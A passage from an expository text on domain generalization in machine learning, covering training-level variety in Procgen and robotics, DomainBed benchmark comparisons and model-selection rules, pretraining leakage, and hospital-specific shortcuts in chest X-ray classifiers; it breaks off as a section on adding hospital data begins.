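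The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones. With 64,000 training mazes, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to the 16 games in the Procgen collection, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

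In many of these games, scores on the training levels also rose once the number of levels passed some threshold, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set includes easier levels that teach skills useful on harder ones.

A large supply of levels doesn't help if the agent never reaches most of them. In another experiment, agents always started at the same first level and had to complete each level to reach the next. The sequence was endless, but they rarely got past the 20th level. In most games they became competent at the early levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers put levels in a random order.

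### Robots in new rooms

Real rooms differ in more ways than the levels of one game, and collecting data from them is expensive. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues trained a robot arm on demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers in 32 environments. One task was to pour from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster, and another was to place a computer mouse on its pad. Each environment had its own bottle or mouse. The researchers tested the robot in eight new environments with two new objects in each. They ran five trials per environment and scored every step of the task, with 1 as a perfect score.

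With one environment and all of its demonstrations, the robot scored 0.05 on pouring and 0.13 on placing the mouse. The raw scores allow a comparison between adding environments with all their demonstrations, about 110 each, and spreading a fixed total of about 450 over more environments:

| Training environments | Pouring, all demonstrations | Pouring, about 450 in total | Mouse, all demonstrations | Mouse, about 450 in total |
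|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement from adding environments remains when the total number of demonstrations is fixed. On the mouse task, going from 4 to 32 environments raises the score by 0.46 with a fixed total and by 0.53 with a growing one. The extra data matters more for pouring, where the gains are 0.18 and 0.28. Adding environments can also leave too few demonstrations in each. With only about 230 demonstrations in total, the pouring score peaked at 0.69 with 8 environments and fell to 0.58 with 32, when each supplied about seven.

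Adding demonstrations without adding environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and 64 objects, raising the number of demonstrations from 400 to 6,400 changed the score on the pouring task from 0.78 to 0.73 and left the score on the mouse task at 0.63. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as many environments as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. With 32 training environments, they reached success rates between 85% and 92.5% in new environments on four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging chargers.

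They describe the effect of more environments by a power law,

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the score, $X$ is the number of environments, each with its own object, and $\alpha$ is negative. Fitting this to the six mouse scores reduces the shortfall $1 - S$ by about 38% with every doubling of $X$. The measured shortfall fell by only 2% from one environment to two and by 62% from 16 to 32, so the fit is rough. From it, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, but they didn't test this.

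The results also depended on pretraining, without which 32 environments were far from enough. With 32 environments and half of the demonstrations, the robot scored 0.90 on pouring when its vision network started from DINOv2 and 0.03 when the same network started from random weights.

### Later robot studies, and cases where variety didn't help

More recent work in simulation partly confirms these findings. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a robot learned to stack cups from a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations, spread over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds, even though the largest set averaged only one demonstration per world. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that success from new camera angles rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with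 10,000. The number of altered views per scene was fixed, so the total amount of data probably grew with the number of environments. With 10,000 environments, doubling the views per scene from 10 to 20 raised success to 48%.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, entirely in simulated houses. Increasing the number of environments had little effect when the total was fixed at 50,000 demonstrations of picking up objects. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 did help when the environments and object classes stayed the same. These results are nearly the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found.

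Several things could explain the disagreement. The researchers suggest that strong pretrained vision may already supply the variety that new environments would add. Each simulated house also has several rooms, so even their smallest set may have contained many different backgrounds. If it did, performance may have levelled off before the range they tested. They say that tests with fewer environments might be needed to settle the trend. The real-world tests were also small, with 30 trials for each policy. If a robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 31% to 69%, wide enough to hide a substantial improvement.

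*MolmoB0T* also tests object variety. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100 improved success in simulation, but success on the real robot soon levelled off. The simulated test used new houses and objects similar to those in training, while the real-robot test involved a change from simulated to real images and physics. So a gain on unseen domains within the simulator did not carry over to a domain outside it, although the small number of real trials leaves some doubt.

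Some kinds of variety can do harm. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a wider range of tasks helped more than additional demonstrations of each task, but that using many different demonstrators could hinder learning. People carry out the same movement at different speeds, so the robot may receive different target actions for the same situation. This resembles posterior drift between annotators. Correcting for differences in speed improved performance substantially. The study also found that a policy could transfer to a new type of robot without training on data from several types.

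*EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of first-person videos for training robots, was designed to separate the effect of varying the demonstrators from the effect of varying the scenes. One experiment kept the training data at two hours in a single scene, but varied the number of demonstrators from one person recording 120 minutes to 16 people recording 7.5 minutes each. The test used a 17th person. Other experiments spread four or eight hours over several scenes. Both kinds of variety mattered, but their relative importance depended on the task.

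Experiments can also fix the number of domains and change only the kind of variety. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares two sets of eight training tasks, one with a single object in eight scenes and the other with eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes did 6.6 percentage points better on unseen scenes, and varying the objects did 9.4 points better on unseen objects. One of the two training methods tested left the robot worse on unseen objects than it was before the extra training. A developer who doesn't know whether the next site will have different rooms or different objects can't predict from the number of training domains which of these results will apply.

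## Benchmarks that hold out a whole domain

Most methods for domain generalization use domain labels to look for signals that are stable across domains. Researchers test whether the labels help by comparing these methods with pooled training in leave-one-domain-out tests. By 2020 the published comparisons were hard to trust because papers differed in their networks, datasets and ways of choosing training settings, and some left out how the settings were chosen.

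Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run every method under the same conditions. The figures below come from its first version (July 2020), which has seven image datasets and nine training methods. Later versions add methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* counts 14.

For "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of training settings for each method and each left-out domain, and trained a network with each combination. They then compared three rules for choosing one of the 20 networks. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On the datasets other than the two versions of MNIST, they used a ResNet-50 and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

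The table shows accuracy on left-out domains for the networks that do best on held-back images from the training domains. CORAL penalises differences between the training domains in the mean and covariance of their features.

| Dataset | What changes between domains | Domains | Classes | Pooled training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 6 | 10 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
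| PACS | Style | 4 | 7 | 85.7% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| VLCS | Collection of photographs | 4 | 5 | 77.4% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Office-Home | Style | 4 | 65 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| Colored MNIST | Reliability of colour | 3 | 2 | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 10 | 47.2% | 46.4% | 47.9% |
| DomainNet | Style | 6 | 345 | 41.2% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| Average | | | | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% |

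Across the three rules, the largest gain in average accuracy over pooled training was 0.9 points, achieved by MMD, a method related to CORAL. Worst-domain training averaged 65.5%, mostly because it reached only 33.7% on DomainNet.

Pooled training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that this was due to the larger network, the varied images and the careful tuning, and note that other methods might improve with the same changes. They describe varying the images as a way of removing features. For example, frequently using grey versions of the training images makes a network less likely to rely on colour. This works if the developer happens to remove the features that will change in the new domain.

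### What the averages combine

The scores in the table don't measure how much the change of domain lowers accuracy. DomainNet has 345 classes, so 41% is far better than guessing, and a network trained on data from the test domain would also make many errors.

The 52.0% accuracy measured on Colored MNIST is probably an average of two good results and one very bad one, although it is close to chance for two classes. In DomainBed's three domains, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 10% domain is left out, the best rule for the pooled training data follows colour and scores 10% on the held-out domain. When either of the others is left out, the training data includes the 10% domain, so colour agrees with at most half of the pooled labels, and the best rule uses shape and scores 75%. The average across the three held-out domains would be 53.3%, close to the measured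 52.0%.

The choice of domains therefore greatly affects the score. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to these three. Accuracy on the worst domain remained far below the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, but came much closer to it when colour agreed only 20% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation of when a third training domain makes shape the better rule.

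Rotated MNIST also mixes easier and harder tests. With a middle angle left out (15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees), pooled training reached about 99% accuracy, since it had training digits at both smaller and larger angles. Only the tests that leave out 0 or 75 degrees require extrapolation, and accuracy on them was 95.6% and 96.7%. The error was three to four times as high as for the middle angles, though still small.

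### Shifts that occur in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that some of these datasets reflect a realistic problem, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a small set of cartoons. They suggest hospitals and cities as more useful domains.

Koh and colleagues' WILDS collection has domains of this kind, including hospitals, wildlife cameras, and satellite images from different places and years. As the wheat example showed, the loss of accuracy can be large even after allowing for harder test images. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that methods that do very well on artificial tasks still have large gaps on WILDS.

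Methods designed for domain generalization have had little more success on WILDS than on DomainBed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared its own method with published results for others, including CORAL, IRM and worst-domain training, on four WILDS datasets. Most of the methods did about as well as pooled training. The paper's own method did better than pooled training on almost all four datasets, but its developers reported those figures themselves.

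A network's accuracy on one left-out domain can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. On the tissue slides, the pooled networks that Galstyan and colleagues trained from scratch made far more errors at the test hospital than at the other unseen hospital, which the researchers used to choose settings.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, a developer tries several training settings and keeps the network that does best on held-back data. This works because the held-back data come from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalization, no such data exist for the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

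"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares three rules for choosing among 20 networks trained with different settings. The first picks the network with the best accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar to them. The second, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, trains extra networks, each without one of the training domains, and keeps the settings that do best on the domains left out. It assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, are drawn from a single distribution over domains, called a meta-distribution. The third, the oracle rule, uses labelled images from the test domain, so it is not a fair way to score a method, but it can show whether any of the 20 networks was accurate on that domain.

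The rule made an enormous difference for IRM on Colored MNIST:

| Rule for choosing the network | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A network that uses only shape can score at most 75%, so 70.2% is a good result. IRM can find the stable signal, but without images from the reversed domain, the developer can't tell which networks have found it. On held-back training images, a network that follows colour scores higher than one that follows shape, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring network will pick one that follows colour. Tuning this way repeats the mistake of pooled training, whatever the training method.

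Cross-validation does even worse here, probably because there are only two training domains at a time. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, a network trained on either domain learns a colour rule that is right only 10% of the time on the other. A network that has learned nothing is right half the time, so cross-validation may favour settings under which networks learn very little. If this happens in two of the three tests and the network follows colour in the third, the average accuracy is about 37%, close to the measured results.

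IRM's advantage over pooled training under the oracle rule comes from Colored MNIST. Across all seven datasets, IRM averages 69.2% accuracy and pooled training 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averages about 69.0% and pooled training 70.7%, even with perfect knowledge of which of IRM's 20 networks to choose.

On Terra Incognita, the oracle rule also raises the accuracy of pooled training from 47.2% to 52.7%, a far larger gain than any change of method gives under the ordinary rule. Oracle results are about two points higher on average, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take as a sign that better selection rules could help. But the oracle rule needs labelled images from the new domain, and a developer who had those could also train on them.

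### Whether accuracy on the training domains predicts accuracy elsewhere

Choosing a network by its accuracy on the training domains makes sense if networks that do better there also do better on unseen domains. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021) with about 12,000 networks. They trained each network on the pooled data from its training domains within Rotated MNIST, VLCS or PACS, and tried 100 random combinations of settings for each choice of training domains.

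The rank correlation between error on the training domains and error on an unseen domain averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order on both. In a regression, error on the training domains accounted for 61% of the variation in error on the unseen domain. Error on the training domains is therefore useful for predicting error on an unseen one, but networks with the same accuracy on the training domains often differed considerably on the unseen domain.

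Vedantam and colleagues also used these networks to test the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The joint error was small, so a single classifier on the network's features could do well on both the training and the unseen domains. The divergence was large, which made the bound loose. Networks could still do well on an unseen domain whose features were easy to tell apart from those of the training domains. New points can lie far from the training points and still be on the correct side of the decision boundary.

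The bound was also of little use for ranking networks. One version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the true error on the unseen domain, but this fell to 0.14 without the joint error, which requires labels from that domain. A simpler measure, the uncertainty of a network's predictions on the unseen domain, had a correlation of 0.73, but computing it requires unlabelled images from that domain. Training-domain error had a slightly lower correlation overall but did better on VLCS and PACS.

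Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models' accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with their accuracy on shifted data, both for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. The correlations held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. They were weaker for the tissue slides in WILDS and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

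Accuracy on a new domain can be much lower than on the old ones even when the two are strongly correlated. If every network scored 15 points lower on images from new cameras than on images from old ones, the correlation would be perfect. The developer could confidently choose the best network but would still need to know about the 15-point drop before using it. The surest way to improve accuracy on new cameras would then be to improve it on the old ones, which may be why ordinary improvements to networks have helped so much on DomainBed.

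### When a benchmark can't expose a domain-specific signal

Accuracy on familiar data can also be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data, so that networks that do better on the first do worse on the second. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. They prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under these conditions, and report that domain-specific signals can also make the correlation negative.

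Colored MNIST makes it easy to see when each pattern occurs. Consider networks that differ only in how often they follow shape when it conflicts with colour. The table shows their accuracy on the two original training domains, on the reversed domain, and on a new domain where colour is right 80% of the time:

| Conflicts in which the network follows shape | Training domains | Reversed domain | Domain with 80% correct colours |
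|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 10% | 80% |
| Half | 80% | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| All | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy on the reversed domain falls by 6.5 points for every point gained in training accuracy. On the domain with 80% correct colours, accuracy rises with training accuracy, and the network that relies entirely on colour scores highest. Anyone who tested only on this second domain would conclude that relying on colour does no harm, and would give the lowest rank to a method that successfully removed that reliance.

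Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a benchmark does not test whether a model relies on domain-specific signals if accuracy on training and unseen domains rises together. The positive correlations that Vedantam and colleagues found on VLCS and PACS suggest that this criticism applies to much of DomainBed. If so, IRM's failure to beat pooled training on DomainBed is weak evidence about how it would perform on a domain where a signal reverses.

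However, the benchmarks may resemble the shifts that most developers will face. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) found that models using all the available features were more accurate on new domains than models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome, even though causal features are a natural candidate for stable signals. The last column of the table shows how this can happen. Colour is less reliable there than in training but still more reliable than shape, so dropping it lowers accuracy.

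The two findings are compatible because using every signal can give the best accuracy on most new domains but very low accuracy on a few. On Colored MNIST, whether ignoring colour raises average accuracy depends on how common domains are in which the correlation between colour and label reverses. A benchmark with three or four unseen domains can't measure how common such reversals are, even if it includes one.

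### Test data that leaks in through pretraining and tuning

A held-out domain may also be more familiar to the model than it appears. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways information about the test domain can reach a model. One is pretraining on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs resemble those in several benchmarks. The other is using test results to choose training settings.

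To study pretraining, they compared two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. They either trained the whole network on the training domains or kept its features fixed and trained only the last layer. Training only the last layer depends more on what the network learned from ImageNet. On PACS, they also measured how far each style is from ImageNet, with a standard distance between image collections called FID:

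| Left-out style | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Adjusting the features to paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy on photographs, so the high score on photographs is little evidence of learning from those three styles. Training the whole network added 31 points on sketches, so in that case the network did learn something useful from the other styles. On Office-Home, training only the last layer was better for three of the four domains and averaged 67.9%, against 65.5% for training the whole network.

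Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without category labels, or not pretraining at all. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled images using a method called MoCo-v2, training the whole network on Office-Home gave 57.3% accuracy, and training only the last layer gave 43.4%. They interpret the reversal as a sign of less leakage. It could also mean that these features are weaker, which would lower accuracy when only the last layer is trained. The pretraining also still uses ImageNet's photographs, though not their labels.

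Good results from fixed features don't prove leakage either. Training only the last layer also worked well on the tissue slides in the study by Galstyan and colleagues, and ImageNet is unlikely to contain such images. Pretraining may teach features that are useful on many unfamiliar images. Yu and colleagues accept this and recommend the strongest available pretraining for high accuracy, but they want to measure how much a method learns from the training domains.

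They estimated leakage through tuning by comparing the ordinary selection rule with the oracle rule. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings, using test results to choose settings raised average accuracy by 1.26 points. The increase fell to 0.72 points when the same settings had to be used for three test domains. On one half of DomainNet, the increase was only 0.07 points even without that requirement. These increases are small, but a one-point gain over pooled training is also small.

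In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues describe leaving out one domain at a time as a compromise researchers make because their datasets have few domains. Their dataset has more than 200,000 photographs in 80 categories, with ten types of surroundings or conditions that all categories share, such as grass, water and dim light. It is large enough to train a ResNet-50 from scratch and to test one network on several unseen domains.

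### Methods that now beat pooled training

Yu and colleagues used unlabelled pretraining to retest ten methods on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++. On the last two, they left out two domains at a time, so that each network had to work on both. The table compares the average accuracy of six methods with that of pooled training, first under the usual DomainBed procedure and then in the new tests:

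| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, unlabelled pretraining | Vision transformer, unlabelled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

SWAD is the only method with a clear gain in all three columns. It averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it. It trains on the pooled data without comparing domains to identify stable signals. Fishr, SagNet, CORAL and IRM are all designed to find some kind of invariance across domains. Of these, only CORAL kept a gain, which nearly disappeared with the vision transformer.

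The new tests changed the pretraining on all five datasets and the number of left-out domains on two of them. With the ResNet-50, SWAD still beat pooled training on the other three, by 0.8 points on VLCS, 2.1 on PACS and 5.3 on Office-Home. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to depend on ImageNet's labels.

It is less clear that unlabelled pretraining ranks the other methods correctly. As evidence, Yu and colleagues compared the rankings with those of networks trained from scratch, and found a rank correlation of 0.26 for labelled pretraining and about 0.6 for each of the two unlabelled versions. But with only ten methods, even a correlation of 0.6 is not significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level.

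A method's gain over pooled training also depends on how well the pooled networks were trained. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) trained their own pooled networks for the five DomainBed datasets other than the two versions of MNIST. These networks averaged 65.7% accuracy, compared with 63.8% in the original study. The whole increase came from Terra Incognita, DomainNet and, to a small extent, Office-Home. SWAD's published average is 66.9%, so its advantage over pooled training falls from 3.1 points to 1.2.

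Their method removes weights from a pooled network if some training domains would increase them and others would decrease them. With 40% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 65.9%, only 0.2 points above pooled training. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on PACS and fell by 3.1 on Terra Incognita. They describe the version with 20% of the weights removed as the best method on Terra Incognita, at 53.2%, although their pooled network scored 54.2%. The method can make a network smaller with little loss of accuracy, but on these averages it hardly improves accuracy on new domains.

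*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 preprint, reports a larger gain. Its method, MESSI, divides the last part of a network into six experts and makes features similar only across the domains each expert handles. Its accuracy averaged 66.2% across PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, compared with 61.9% for pooled training with the same pretrained network, the small vision transformer DeiT-S.

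Part of that gain comes from the design of the network. On PACS, pooled training reached 86.2% with the plain transformer and 89.1% with the experts added, while the full method reached 90.9%. Of the 4.7 points gained, 2.9 came from adding the experts and 1.8 from the new way of training them. The full method took about 12 times as long to train as a pooled ResNet-50.

The same experiments suggest why methods that align features across all domains so rarely beat pooling. When the researchers did this in the network with experts, accuracy on PACS fell from 89.1% to 87.1%. They argue that a signal shared by photographs and paintings but absent from sketches can still be useful, and that complete alignment removes it. In a test on digits with varying colours and angles, they increased the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of training fixed. CORAL's accuracy first rose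 and then fell, by 2.6 points from its peak with the weakest alignment penalty and by 7.9 with the strongest. Each domain also had less data as more were added, which may have contributed to the fall.

These 2026 gains have yet to pass the kind of test that Yu and colleagues applied to SWAD. Sazdar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet throughout, and MESSI also started from a pretrained network for its main results. Pooled training started from the same pretrained network as the new method in both comparisons, so leakage would inflate a gain only if the new method preserved more of what the network learned in pretraining. This is a particular concern for MIRO, another recent method, which is designed to keep features close to the pretrained ones. MIRO averaged 65.9% in the comparison by Sazdar and colleagues, 0.2 points above their pooled networks.

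## Hospital data: what happens when sites are combined

Merging records from two hospitals can create a domain-specific signal that neither set contains alone. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at the other, recognising the hospital helps a network predict the disease. Within either hospital, this signal is useless because it is the same for every patient.

Medical studies usually measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

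Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 30% have the disease at the first but only 1% at the second. A model gives everyone at the first hospital a high score and everyone at the second a low one. We can match each of the 310 patients who have the disease with each of the 1,690 who don't:

| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Share of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Second hospital | 56.7% | Right |
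| Either hospital | Same hospital | 42.0% | Tie |
| Second hospital | First hospital | 1.3% | Wrong |

The AUC is 0.567 + 0.420/2, or about 0.78, even though the model uses only the hospital where each patient was treated. At a single new hospital, every patient would get the same score, so the AUC would be 0.5.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this on 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Indiana University network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table shows the AUC for new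 patients:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, which fell to 0.815 in Indiana. But 0.931 greatly overstates how well it detected pneumonia, since its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. That figure is higher than in the example above because most of the test images came from the NIH, and nearly all of the NIH images were free of pneumonia.

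Their figures also imply that about 74% of the pairs in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. The network must have ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly to reach an AUC of 0.931.

Pooling may even have helped at the unseen site, Indiana, where the pooled network had a higher AUC than either single-hospital network. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network and 0.674 to 0.838 for the one trained at Mount Sinai.

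As with the wheat images, the raw gaps between hospitals are misleading. The Mount Sinai network's AUC was 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai, but only 0.033 below that of the network trained at the NIH. The NIH network's AUC dropped by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, where it was 0.107 below that of the local network. Part of that 0.107 gap may come from the amount of data, since the Mount Sinai network trained on about ten times as many images with pneumonia.

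### How the hospital shows in the image

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But the token wasn't necessary, because most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Networks can also tell general photograph collections apart, but in the hospital data the source helps to predict the label.

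The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's portable scans taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia rates in these scans were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

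To isolate the effect of prevalence, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the difference between the hospitals varied. The third column below uses the same calculation as the two-hospital example.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, pooled test | Network's AUC, Indiana |
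|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease was equally common at the pooled hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test set. As the difference in prevalence grew, it did better on the pooled test set and worse in Indiana. The improvement on the pooled test set is strong evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue when disease rates differ between hospitals.

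The fall in Indiana is less certain, again because it is based on only 39 cases. It may have a second cause. In the most uneven sets, only about 10 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia came from the low-prevalence hospital, so almost all the network's examples of pneumonia came from one source.

A network that recognises which hospital a scan came from will not necessarily have a lower AUC at a new hospital. If it raised every score there by the same amount, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, wouldn't change. The AUC falls if the clues to the hospital vary among the new hospital's own patients, as they would if only some had portable scans, or if the network learned less about lungs because those clues were easier to learn. Even an equal shift can still harm yes-or-no diagnoses by moving patients across the threshold.

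### When a second hospital makes results worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no diagnosis on four public chest X-ray datasets, treating each as a hospital. They trained networks for nine labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding". For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they compared training on the first hospital with training on both, which gave 108 settings. They tested on both hospitals and divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether the label applied. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

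Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings (47 of 108). When the total number of training images was held fixed, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more images.

The two-hospital network was tested only on hospitals that supplied its training data, so these results don't show how it would perform at a third. The harm from adding images is still surprising, because they came from one of the two test hospitals and made the training data more like the test data.

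Compton and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the hospital shortcut. If a condition is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that predicts it for everyone at A and nobody at B is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, but wrong about A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, adding a hospital raised accuracy for the groups the shortcut gets right and lowered it for the groups it gets wrong. This pattern matters because adding a hospital with little disease could also lower accuracy on sick patients without any shortcut, by making the network less likely to diagnose anyone.

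The effect of adding training data from a second hospital also depended on the disease. It almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, although the prevalence of both conditions varied greatly between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to detect, so a network may benefit more from using cues to which hospital an image came from. This is consistent with Colored MNIST, where networks rely on colour because shape is the weaker signal.

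The features of every trained network could separate the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from that network's training data. The same features predicted disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy. A network trained to identify the hospital from an 8 by 8 pixel patch at the centre of the image was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Balancing the hospitals

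One remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals, which Compton and colleagues did by discarding images without the disease from the hospital with lower prevalence. In 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had hurt, balanced data gave better worst-group accuracy than unbalanced data. But training on two balanced hospitals beat training on one in only 33 of those settings. In 26 of the 61 settings where adding a second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse.

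The simplest reason a balanced pair can do worse than a single hospital is that balancing discards data. Across all settings, the pair did worse 27% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the total number of images was the same.

Compton and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Puli and colleagues that balancing can fail when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Suppose a haze over the lungs can come from either disease or the scanner at one hospital. After balancing, the hospital alone doesn't predict whether a patient is sick. But it still helps to interpret the haze, so a network can predict better by using clues to the hospital, and those clues may mean something else at a third hospital. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the features for that label predicted the hospital least accurately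 (93%, against 99%).

### Choosing which hospitals to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) ask which outside data a hospital should add to its own. They predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patients per hospital for training and 400 for testing. They used logistic regression, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network (an LSTM).

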